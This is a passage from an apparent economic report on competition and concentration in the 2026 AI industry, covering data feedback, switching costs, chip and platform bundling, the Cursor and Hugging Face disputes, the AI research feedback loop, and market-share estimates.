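User data matters to foundation models, but less than to search engines. Developers can see from conversations which answers people accept, correct or abandon, and can train the next model on those conversations. Korinek and Vipra judge that this data is not the main source of improvement. They mention a 2024 forecast that about 70% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-5 would be synthetic, or computer-generated. Synthetic data makes computing power more important and users less so, which may help a company with many chips and few customers.

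Even where user data does improve a model, the firm with the most data may not pull ahead. Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour a firm that is behind if the returns to additional data fall quickly enough. In an invented example, a leader has 100 million conversations and a laggard has 10 million, and both double their totals over the next year. In the table, n is the number of conversations in millions.

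| Quality as a function of n | Leader | Laggard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| √n | 10.0 → 14.1 | 3.2 → 4.5 | 6.8 → 9.7 |
| log₁₀ n | 2.0 → 2.3 | 1.0 → 1.3 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| 100 − 100/n | 99.0 → 99.5 | 90.0 → 95.0 | 9.0 → 4.5 |

In every row, the leader collects ten times as much new data as the laggard. The leader moves further ahead with the square root, where returns fall slowly, and the gap stays the same with the logarithm. In the last row, the laggard closes half the gap because the leader has almost nothing left to learn.

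The value of additional user data probably falls faster for some tasks than for others. A company that has seen a hundred million requests for a polite email is unlikely to learn much from the next million, but records of a coding agent's failures in unusual software may stay valuable for longer. Korinek and Vipra made their judgement in 2024, before agents were in wide use, and did not quantify it. A developer could measure how much its users' data improves a model by training the same model with and without it, but outsiders lack the data to do so.

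Customers own some of the most useful data. Gans distinguishes the data that trains a model from the data it needs when it is used, such as a patient's record. A hospital that adapts a model to its own treatment records can usually take those records to another supplier, so this kind of data does not help a developer keep its customers.

Rivals can also learn from the leader's product through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This can give a rival some of the stronger model's abilities without the users or experiments behind them. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Musk admitted in court that xAI had done this with OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms of service prohibit it, but a company that sells answers to millions of people will find such a rule hard to enforce.

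### How hard it is to leave

A person who dislikes one chatbot can open another in a few seconds. Many programmers reach models through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets one program use another, and they can often switch suppliers by editing a few lines of code. Korinek and Vipra nevertheless expect inertia to protect the market leader. People keep using what they know, and a flat monthly fee discourages them from paying for a second service.

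The programming tool Cursor, which let users choose among models from several developers, provided a partial test in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, responded that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of the tool's traffic, though he had reason to play down the loss. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) advised users that they could simply select another model. They could also connect their own OpenAI account, but then OpenAI's models would not work with Cursor's autocomplete, background agents or automations. The model was therefore easier to replace than the features Cursor had built around it.

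Anthropic's results also suggest that customers respond to quality. Mowshowitz links the company's slower third quarter to users' dislike of several Claude releases and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra model, although he mentions claims that demand is always lower at that time of year.

Large businesses may find it harder to switch models. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, claims that a lead on benchmarks halves in six to twelve months while switching costs do not fade. According to Fideres, switching costs might last because a company connects a model to its databases, builds agents around it and trains its staff to use those agents. Companies did much the same with SAP's business software, which they rarely abandon even though other software could do the job.

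Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on AI and would have to spend $600,000 to rebuild everything for another supplier. Over three years, the new supplier would have to be 20% cheaper just to match the cost of staying. But if AI tools could convert the workflows automatically for $60,000, a 2% discount would be enough. Fideres considers such automatic conversion possible, and adds that businesses can avoid depending on one developer by running open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own machines. Fideres sees it as an open question whether the cost of conversion will fall faster than companies build new connections.

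Personal agents could be the hardest AI products to leave. Max von Thun directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (November 2026), he argued that developers want to sell agents precisely because the underlying models have become interchangeable. An agent learns its user's preferences and gets access to their email, calendar and bank accounts, while a rival agent would start with none of this. Google already bundles its agent with Search and Android, Microsoft with Office, and Meta with WhatsApp and Instagram. Von Thun accepts that the market for agents is still competitive, but he thinks these advantages could soon tip it toward monopoly or oligopoly.

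Lock-in alone would not tip the market. If five companies each have a fifth of the users and nobody can leave, the market stays divided into fifths. For it to tip, one company has to win most of the new users, and in von Thun's account bundling would make that happen. But Google, Microsoft and Meta control different platforms, and many people use all three. Bundling could therefore squeeze out independent companies such as Anthropic and still leave several large agents competing in an oligopoly, much like the rest of the technology industry.

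A common reply is that standards could make agents easy to replace. To switch agents, a user would have to move memories, permissions and connections to other services. The old agent could export its memories as ordinary text, which any other language model can read. The user could grant the permissions again, which would be tedious but not expensive. Connections become portable if every service uses the same protocol. Anthropic released an open standard of this kind, the Model Context Protocol, in 2024, and OpenAI and Google have since adopted it.

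The reply works only if the services cooperate, because a common standard does not oblige them to admit other companies' agents. Fideres notes that Microsoft's Copilot has deep access to Office and Teams while rival assistants can do little more than read from them, and that Amazon has tried to stop the start-up Perplexity's shopping agent from buying on its site. Von Thun therefore wants governments to require interoperability, so that companies could not decide which agents to admit. Exported memories would also omit anything an agent had learned but not written down.

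### Foreclosure and bundling

A company that controls something its rivals need may gain by withholding it. Suppose a chip company also sells an AI model, and a rival developer depends on its chips. Refusing to supply the rival costs the chip company $20 million in lost profit. Without the chips, the rival's model falls behind, and its customers, who are worth $100 million a year in profit, switch to other models. If 30% of them choose the chip company's model, the company gains $30 million, more than it lost by refusing. If only 10% do, because most prefer a third developer, it gains $10 million and loses money overall.

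Foreclosure requires a rival with no good substitute for the input and an integrated company that can capture enough of the rival's customers. The company can refuse outright to supply the rival, or achieve the same effect less visibly by delivering late, raising prices or providing poor technical support.

Bundling extends a company's power from one product to another. Suppose a data-centre builder can buy network equipment from a dominant chip company for $10 million or equally good equipment from a specialist for $9 million. The chip company then reserves its scarce processors for customers who also buy its network equipment. If going without those processors would cost the builder $5 million, it will buy the more expensive equipment. To win the order, the specialist would have to cut its price from $9 million to less than $5 million.

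American investigators suspect something similar of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. According to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*, the Department of Justice has explored whether Nvidia offered more chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from the start-up Groq. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, describes an earlier concern that Nvidia penalised buyers who also used other companies' chips. Nvidia has acknowledged favouring customers who would put its chips to use quickly. That may be a sensible way to ration chips in a shortage, but it is hard for an outsider to tell whether Nvidia is doing this or rewarding loyalty.

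Integration can also lower prices, as Korinek and Vipra stress. Suppose computing power for a service costs $20 per customer, and the number of customers is 100 minus the price in dollars. If one monopolist sells the computing power and another sells the service, the first charges $60 per customer, the second adds its own margin and charges $80, and 20 people buy. If a single company did both, its most profitable price would be $60, 40 people would buy, and total profit would rise from $1,200 to $1,600. The gain comes from removing one of two monopoly margins, so it disappears where competition has already removed those margins. A company that makes its own chips, as Google does, can also design chip and model together without fear that an outside supplier will raise prices once the design depends on it.

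Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three largest American cloud companies, could harm Anthropic because they all rent computing power to it, resell its Claude models and offer competing ones. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic made 48% of its sales through their marketplaces in early 2026, up from 11% in 2023, and warns in its filing that they could favour their own models. But they have strong reasons not to harm it, since Anthropic must pay the three at least $269 billion over the coming years, and Amazon and Google own stakes in it that will be worth far more if it succeeds. Anthropic can also play the three off against one another. OpenAI had less choice in 2025, when close to half of its total costs went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

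### Hugging Face and Cursor

Two acquisitions in 2026 led to disputes over these possibilities. In September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, for $12.93 billion. The site hosts more than three million models and has 18 million users, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would continue to support other companies' chips and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's. Critics answered that Nvidia could keep this promise and still make the models run fastest on its own hardware.

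Nvidia has little reason to close Hugging Face to other developers' models, because free models give people a reason to buy chips, which are its main business. Supporters of the deal argue that it would strengthen American open-source AI against Chinese competition. But selling chips also gives Nvidia a motive to hinder rival chip designers such as AMD, which use the site to test and promote their products. The deal is therefore a greater danger to competition in chips than in models.

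Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. By late October the Department of Justice had begun asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such questions are routine in a merger review, and the inquiry may lead to no action.

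The Cursor dispute ended sooner. Musk's company SpaceX, which had already absorbed xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026) explains that Cursor had become popular partly because it was neutral among model developers, and now it belonged to one of them. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI would provide no future models to Cursor and proposed to cut off the existing ones on 12 November. OpenAI cited earlier breaches of contract by Musk's companies, including xAI's breach of OpenAI's terms of service.

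OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new deadline, and on 2 December it announced an agreement to keep supplying models to the tool, by then renamed Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement covers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and strengthens the rules on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

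Withdrawing its models from Cursor would have been a poor way for OpenAI to shut out a rival, whatever its motive. Cursor offered other good models, and Anthropic had promised more computing power for Claude on Cursor, so OpenAI would have lost sales and many of its users to a competitor. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports speculation that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent it data-centre capacity, but neither company has confirmed this. The dispute still harmed competition, because for three months developers could not be sure that a tool they had chosen for its neutrality would remain neutral.

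### How strong each force is

These forces favour different companies. Scale helps whichever developer sells the most, lock-in protects whoever already has the customers, and bundling helps the owners of older platforms.

| Force | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Economies of scale and scope | Strong | Training is expensive and one model serves many industries, though the market has so far grown about as fast as the cost |
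| Network effects | Weak | Users gain little from one another, unless shopping agents become marketplaces |
| Data feedback | Weak, on judgement alone | Korinek and Vipra consider user data secondary but give no measurement |
| Switching costs of chatbots and APIs | Weak | Cursor's users could replace one model with another in the same tool |
| Switching costs of agents and business systems | Unmeasured | Von Thun and Fideres give plausible mechanisms, but the products are too new for a record of who leaves |
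| Vertical integration | Strong in chips, weaker in models | Nvidia's customers have few substitutes, while Cursor had several |

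## Whether a lead in AI research can compound

In the intelligence feedback loop, a developer's better models speed up its research on the next ones by writing code, running experiments and analysing results. Search engines had no close equivalent, because although data from searches helped Google's engineers improve the search engine, it could not do their work for them. The intelligence feedback loop also does not depend on customers. If it is strong enough, a small lead in research could grow until no rival could close it, even in a market where customers can switch suppliers in seconds.

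The most extreme form of the loop is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it had not reached that point. A lead could start to compound much earlier, because the loop only requires that better models make human researchers faster.

### A lead measured in months

Suppose that a developer's capability A grows at the rate

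dA/dt = c × A^φ

where c stands for the staff and computing power it devotes to research, and φ measures how strongly its present capability speeds up further progress. If φ is 0, better models don't help at all and progress is steady. If φ is 1, a developer with twice the capability progresses twice as fast, so capability doubles at regular intervals. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

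*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) measures capability by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power required to train a model of a given standard. A developer that leads by a factor of 2 on this measure can match its rival's model with half the computing power.

If two developers have the same c and φ but one started L months earlier, the follower reaches each capability level L months after the leader. This lag stays constant whatever φ is, but the ratio of their capabilities changes. In the table, t is the time since the leader started from nothing, and T is the date at which the equation would make the leader's capability infinite.

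| φ | Leader's capability divided by follower's | Over time |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | (t / (t − L))^(1/(1 − φ)) | Shrinks toward 1 |
| 1 | e^(cL) | Stays fixed |
| Above 1 | ((T − t + L) / (T − t))^(1/(φ − 1)) | Explodes as t approaches T |

Suppose the lag is four months and the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 today. If φ is 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.40 after a year and 1.06 after ten years. If φ is 1, it stays at 2. If φ is 2, it reaches 3 after two months, 5 after three months and 41 after 3.9 months. No real quantity can become infinite, so the equation must fail before T, but the leader could be very far ahead by then.

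If capability doubles every D months, a leader has 2^(L/D) times the capability of a follower L months behind. A four-month lag therefore means a factor of 2 if capability doubles every four months, and a factor of 16 if it doubles every month. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves between threefold and tenfold a year. At threefold, a four-month lag means a factor of only 1.44. Doubling every four months is an eightfold improvement a year, which is within the cited range, but doubling every month is about 4,100-fold, which is far above it.

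### How strong the loop is

In most industries φ is well below 1, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Cunningham and colleagues report that this holds from agriculture to semiconductors. AI adds a second effect, since better algorithms produce better models, which then help to find better algorithms. If φ is above 1 with both effects included, progress accelerates even when the developer adds no staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

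They test whether this is happening with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They estimate that making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points to a model's score, and that 1% more research effort has historically made algorithms about 1% more efficient. The loop would be just strong enough to sustain itself if each point on the index made research 15% more productive, because those 0.065 points would then add about 1% to research effort, which would make algorithms another 1% more efficient.

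The observed gain in productivity is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become about nine times as productive over the same 16 points. At the observed rate, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of only about 0.6%, so the effect fades.

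Cunningham and colleagues stress that the calculation is rough. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and a lower figure would put the loop further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect that the gain per point has been rising, so the loop could be close to the threshold now even if it was too weak on average.

### Measures of AI-led research

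Anthropic publishes an index, compiled from Slack messages and other internal records, of how much of its research Claude does. At level 3 of its scale, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI works with no person involved. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the share of work at level 4 rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

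The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps with the other tasks, or lower, because people have to check what it produces. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

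The most thorough outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, whose staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, a figure that Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes as very uncertain.

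METR's estimate has several weaknesses. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

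Anthropic's own estimates have moved in the same direction. Its public risk report in August stated that AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version called it plausible that the overall gain exceeded 2. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in September. The later report on Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

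Staff estimates are far higher and much less reliable. In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives another reason to doubt such figures: people may use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Even if the twelvefold gain were accurate, it would meet the 15% threshold only if it came from fewer than about 18 points on the index, and an earlier model, Opus 4.8, already accounted for 16.

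Counting code avoids relying on people's opinions but has other difficulties. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree.

A twofold acceleration would not prove that φ is above 1, because Anthropic's spending on computing rose steeply over the same period, and a self-sustaining loop would accelerate without that increase. It also would not prove that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If two developers speed up equally, the lag between them stays the same but produces a larger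 gap in efficiency. A four-month lead is a twofold gap when efficiency doubles every four months, and a fourfold gap when it doubles every two.

### What lengthens or shortens the lag

The leader and its rival may have different values of c. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which produces better models. If this cycle let the leader progress 25% faster, a lag of four months would grow to seven months within a year.

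So far, the leading company's revenue has not always grown fastest. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year, while that of Anthropic, a younger company, has grown about tenfold. Investors also make computing power less dependent on sales, because they finance much of the industry's spending in expectation of future profits. A developer that is behind can buy as many chips as the leader if it can persuade investors that it will catch up.

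Knowledge also spreads to rivals. Korinek and Vipra note that researchers at Google developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, yet Google only later reached the top rank in language models. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which by March 2024 had briefly held first place on a leading public ranking. Distillation lets a rival learn from a model's answers without hiring its developers. The leader's head start in automating research lasts only until followers' models are good enough to automate theirs.

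Leaks can keep a lag from growing even when the leader is always faster. Suppose that the leader gains a quarter of a month on its rival every month, while leaks erase 10% of whatever lag remains. The lag settles where the two effects balance:

0.10 × L = 0.25, so L = 2.5 months

A four-month lead would shrink to two and a half months. If leaks erased only 2% of the lead each month, it would instead grow toward twelve and a half months. Whether a research lead compounds may therefore depend as much on secrecy as on the strength of the feedback loop.

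Sixteen laboratories overtook OpenAI's GPT-4 in little more than a year, which fits the case where much knowledge leaks to rivals and AI does little to speed up research. This is limited evidence about the present, because the models of 2023 could do much less research than today's. Anthropic's redactions suggest that it now thinks it has something to protect. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster.

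### Models that developers do not sell

A developer can also protect its lead by keeping its best models for internal use. This prevents rivals from querying the models to distil them, and lets the developer use all its computing power for research instead of serving customers. The developer loses revenue by doing this, which matters most to companies that depend on sales to pay for chips.

METR found that Anthropic had completed three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and that such internal models accounted for the acceleration it described. Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration is clear only when these models are included, since someone looking only at public models could attribute it to a single jump in capability. Rankings of products on sale can therefore understate a research lead. If the leader uses each new model privately for three months, while a rival four months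 behind releases its models immediately, customers will see a gap of only one month.

Companies may restrict access to their models for safety as well as competitive advantage. A developer might sell a model but reserve its full hacking abilities for a few approved testers. This would not necessarily lengthen the developer's lead over another laboratory, because the public version may still help that laboratory with the research it needs to catch up. If the developer kept the whole model private, the other laboratory would have neither the hacking abilities nor the research help.

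Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how fast the leader is moving. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration. In the separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. An antitrust authority that relied on public benchmarks and market shares could miss such a change for months.

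### The dispute over a decisive lead

Some researchers think that a lead of a few months could become decisive once AI can do all AI research. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Tom Davidson estimated that better software had driven about half of recent AI progress, and argued that full automation might speed up software progress about tenfold. He and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought have since developed this argument, calling the speed-up an intelligence explosion.

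In the lag model, a tenfold speed-up in research would greatly widen a lead. Suppose two developers are four months apart and efficiency doubles every four months. The leader automates its research first and then moves ten times as fast. When the follower reaches the same point four months later, the leader has made 40 months of progress at the old pace, or ten doublings, and is ahead by a factor of 1,024. The follower then speeds up as well, but the ratio stays at 1,024 for as long as both keep up the new pace.

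The argument depends on the speed-up lasting. If software could improve by only three more doublings, the leader would complete them in about five weeks, and the follower would reach the same limit four months after the leader. The leader would then have to turn its temporary advantage into something more durable, such as long contracts, control of chip supplies or, in the worst case, political power.

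Computing power is the most likely obstacle. In 2024, about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If AI produces ten times as many ideas but the laboratory can only test as many as before, progress speeds up only as much as better choices of which ideas to test allow. Attempts to measure how far extra research labour can replace experiments have been inconclusive.

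Some algorithms may also be useful only at a larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. They don't claim that AI works exactly like this, but they think the evidence for some dependence on scale is strong.

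Progress from automation may also stall because AI can't improve some parts of research. Suppose that training requires two processes that each use one unit of computing power. If AI cuts one of them to a hundredth of a unit, the total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so efficiency does not quite double. Progress would speed up briefly and then slow until AI learned to improve the other process.

These objections have become somewhat weaker. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Experts at a July 2025 workshop, described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, also disagreed about how far automation would go. Some considered a dramatic acceleration possible, while others saw AI as one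 more software tool.

Even full automation of AI research might benefit a rival more than the company that achieved it first. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic expects progress would then depend almost entirely on computing power. A rival that reached full automation four months later with three times as many chips might overtake the leader, particularly if the leader rented its chips from that rival. The research lead would be decisive only if the leader could secure enough computing power before others caught up.

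Faster research would not necessarily produce a better product for every customer. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to accelerate first in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A developer could pull far ahead in these tasks but gain little in work that depends on judgement or on data its models have never seen. It might then dominate the market for software engineering while hospitals and law firms still had several good suppliers.

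## How concentrated the AI industry is in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT received 57% of web visits to the seven largest AI assistants. In a count that included mobile apps, it had about 81% of the use of six assistants that quarter. Both counts relied on Similarweb's estimates. How concentrated the market for assistants appears therefore depends on the measure used, and neither figure covers sales to businesses or the supply of chips.

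### Visits to assistants' websites

ChatGPT's share of AI web traffic fell from 75.7% in February 2025 to 61.7% in February 2026, while Gemini's rose from 5.7% to 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping*. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* puts ChatGPT's share at about 53% in May 2026. Similarweb estimates traffic from a panel of users whose browsing it tracks and from websites that share their own records.

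*Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), compiled from Similarweb data by the marketing agency Momentic, gives shares for the same seven assistants at several dates. The table's last row is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index calculated from those shares.

| Share of web visits | February 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.5% | 73.1% | 54.7% | 56.6% |
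| Gemini | 5.6% | 14.0% | 27.4% | 24.7% |
| Claude | 1.4% | 2.3% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek, Grok, Perplexity and Copilot | 16.6% | 10.5% | 9.7% | 6.9% |
| Concentration index | 6,040 | 5,577 | 3,839 | 3,968 |

The index fell by about a third in 20 months but is still more than twice the 1,800 points at which American agencies call a market highly concentrated. It has risen slightly since April.

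The three largest assistants' combined share of visits hardly changed. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini had 94% in February 2025, just after DeepSeek's launch, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had 93% in October 2026. Claude's rise shows that a small assistant can still join the leading group, but most other small assistants shrank, and Perplexity lost 60% of its visits in a year. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis by the OECD's AI team, finds that people who visit smaller assistants nearly always visit one of the three largest as well.

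ChatGPT lost share without losing many visits, receiving between 5.35 and 6.17 billion a month from July 2025 to October 2026. Total visits to the seven assistants grew by 27% in the year to October, and all of that growth went to rivals. If popularity alone attracted new users, ChatGPT should have gained most of them.

A falling index can also reflect an older company's power. Similarweb attributes Gemini's gains to Google's control of Search, Android and the Workspace office software. When Google wins users from OpenAI this way, the index for assistants falls, even though Google is the larger company and already dominates a neighbouring market.

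Google's distribution probably explains only part of Gemini's rise. Gemini's growth coincided with the release of Gemini 3 and a popular image generator. On American phones, where Google could promote it through Android, Gemini's monthly users rose by only 31% in a year, compared with 87% for ChatGPT and 349% for Claude, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. Gemini's share of web visits also fell in each of the four months after June 2026, though Google still owned the same products. Meta AI is a clearer example of growth through distribution. Meta had placed it inside apps that billions of people already used, and its American users grew by 435%.

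### Apps and assistants inside other products

The marketing agency Graphite counted the use of AI assistants in mobile apps as well as on the web. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports that from July to September 2026, ChatGPT had 81.4% of this use, Claude 6.8%, Gemini 5%, DeepSeek 4%, Grok 1.9% and Perplexity 0.9%. Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 6,720, higher than the web-only figure for early 2025.

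The difference is so large because most people use ChatGPT on their phones. Graphite estimated 61.35 billion ChatGPT sessions in September. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reports 5.9 billion visits to ChatGPT's website in the same month. The web shares therefore cover only about a tenth of ChatGPT's use. Similarweb suggests that OpenAI is better at keeping users in its own app than on the open web, where people can try a rival without installing anything.

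ChatGPT's share is falling even when apps are included. Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* reports that ChatGPT's sessions grew by 24% in a year, while those of all six assistants combined grew by 37%. This implies that ChatGPT's share was about 89% a year earlier. The two measures both show a decline, but their estimates of ChatGPT's share differ by about 25 points.

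The app-tracking firm Apptopia found much lower concentration in apps. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, reports that Apptopia measured a fall in ChatGPT's share from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, when Gemini had 25.2% and Grok 15.2%. Part of the difference in measured concentration may come from Apptopia counting users instead of sessions. If someone opens ChatGPT nine times a day and Gemini once, ChatGPT has 90% of the sessions but each app has one user. Apptopia also found that one in five AI users used more than one app.

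None of these counts measures the use of assistants built into other products well. Microsoft's Copilot runs inside Windows and Office, and much of Gemini's use goes through Android, Google's search app and Workspace. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Google reported 950 million monthly users of the Gemini app in July. Google's monthly count makes Gemini look more popular by comparison, because it includes people who opened the app only once that month, but the figures still suggest a smaller gap than 81% against 5%.

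Google also places AI-written summaries above its search results. Similarweb found them on nearly 40% of American searches, and Graphite found them on 62%. If reading such a summary counts as using an assistant, Google may already be the largest supplier of assistants. Graphite compared AI use with search use in March but dropped the comparison in November because it could not tell how many of the estimated 11.8 billion monthly American sessions in Google's Android app were searches.

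### Sales to businesses

A company that connects Claude to its own software through the API may never visit Claude's website. API sales bring in about 45% of Anthropic's revenue, according to *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic may have similar revenue in 2026, although ChatGPT receives almost five times as many web visits as Claude. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports that Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025. OpenAI's was $13 billion, almost three times as much. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $33 billion. OpenAI's revenue for the whole of 2026 would be between $39 billion and $52 billion if it kept growing three- to fourfold a year, as it had before.

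These figures vary in reliability. OpenAI's come from press reports of its accounts. American rules require a company going public to have its annual accounts audited but allow unaudited figures for part of a year, so the figures for most of Anthropic's growth, which happened in 2026, may be unaudited.

Companies and journalists often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* gives Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 as $11.56 billion, a run rate of about $46 billion. Its revenue in the 12 months to the end of June was less than $20 billion. Comparing a fast-growing company's run rate with another company's annual revenue could make the fast-growing company look more than twice as large as it is.

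Few independent figures exist for shares of the business market. Nolan cites a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures in which Anthropic had about a third of this market, OpenAI 25% and Google about 20%. Those three shares alone add about 2,100 points to the index, which would make the business market highly concentrated, but much less so than the market for consumer assistants. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its survey needs independent confirmation.

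Anthropic's filing shows how widely businesses have adopted Claude but not how many also pay its competitors. More than half of the Fortune 500 each generated at least $100,000 in revenue for Anthropic in the year to September, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. The number of customers generating that much revenue rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year.

The filing also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers as a group spent nine times as much as a year earlier. This does not prove that customers are locked in, because the figure can be this high even when some leave. If ten customers spend $1 each, and two leave while the other eight raise their spending to $11.25 each, the figure is still 900%. Among consumers, Rijo reports that 45% of new users of Claude's website were still using it after six months, up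 from 25%, so more than half still leave within that time.

### The lead among models

Korinek and Vipra first described a market led by GPT-4, but little more than a year later they had to revise that description because 16 laboratories had models that surpassed it. The state of this layer in a single year is therefore a poor basis for predicting its future.

Their later figures make it possible to see how far the lead had really shrunk. They used a leaderboard on which people compare answers from two models without any fixed test. A model that leads another by Δ points should win a comparison with probability

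1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

In November 2024 OpenAI's best model scored 1,340, Google's 1,303, xAI's 1,290 and Anthropic's 1,286. At those scores, OpenAI's model would beat Google's about 55% of the time and Anthropic's about 58%. The four were close substitutes for most users.

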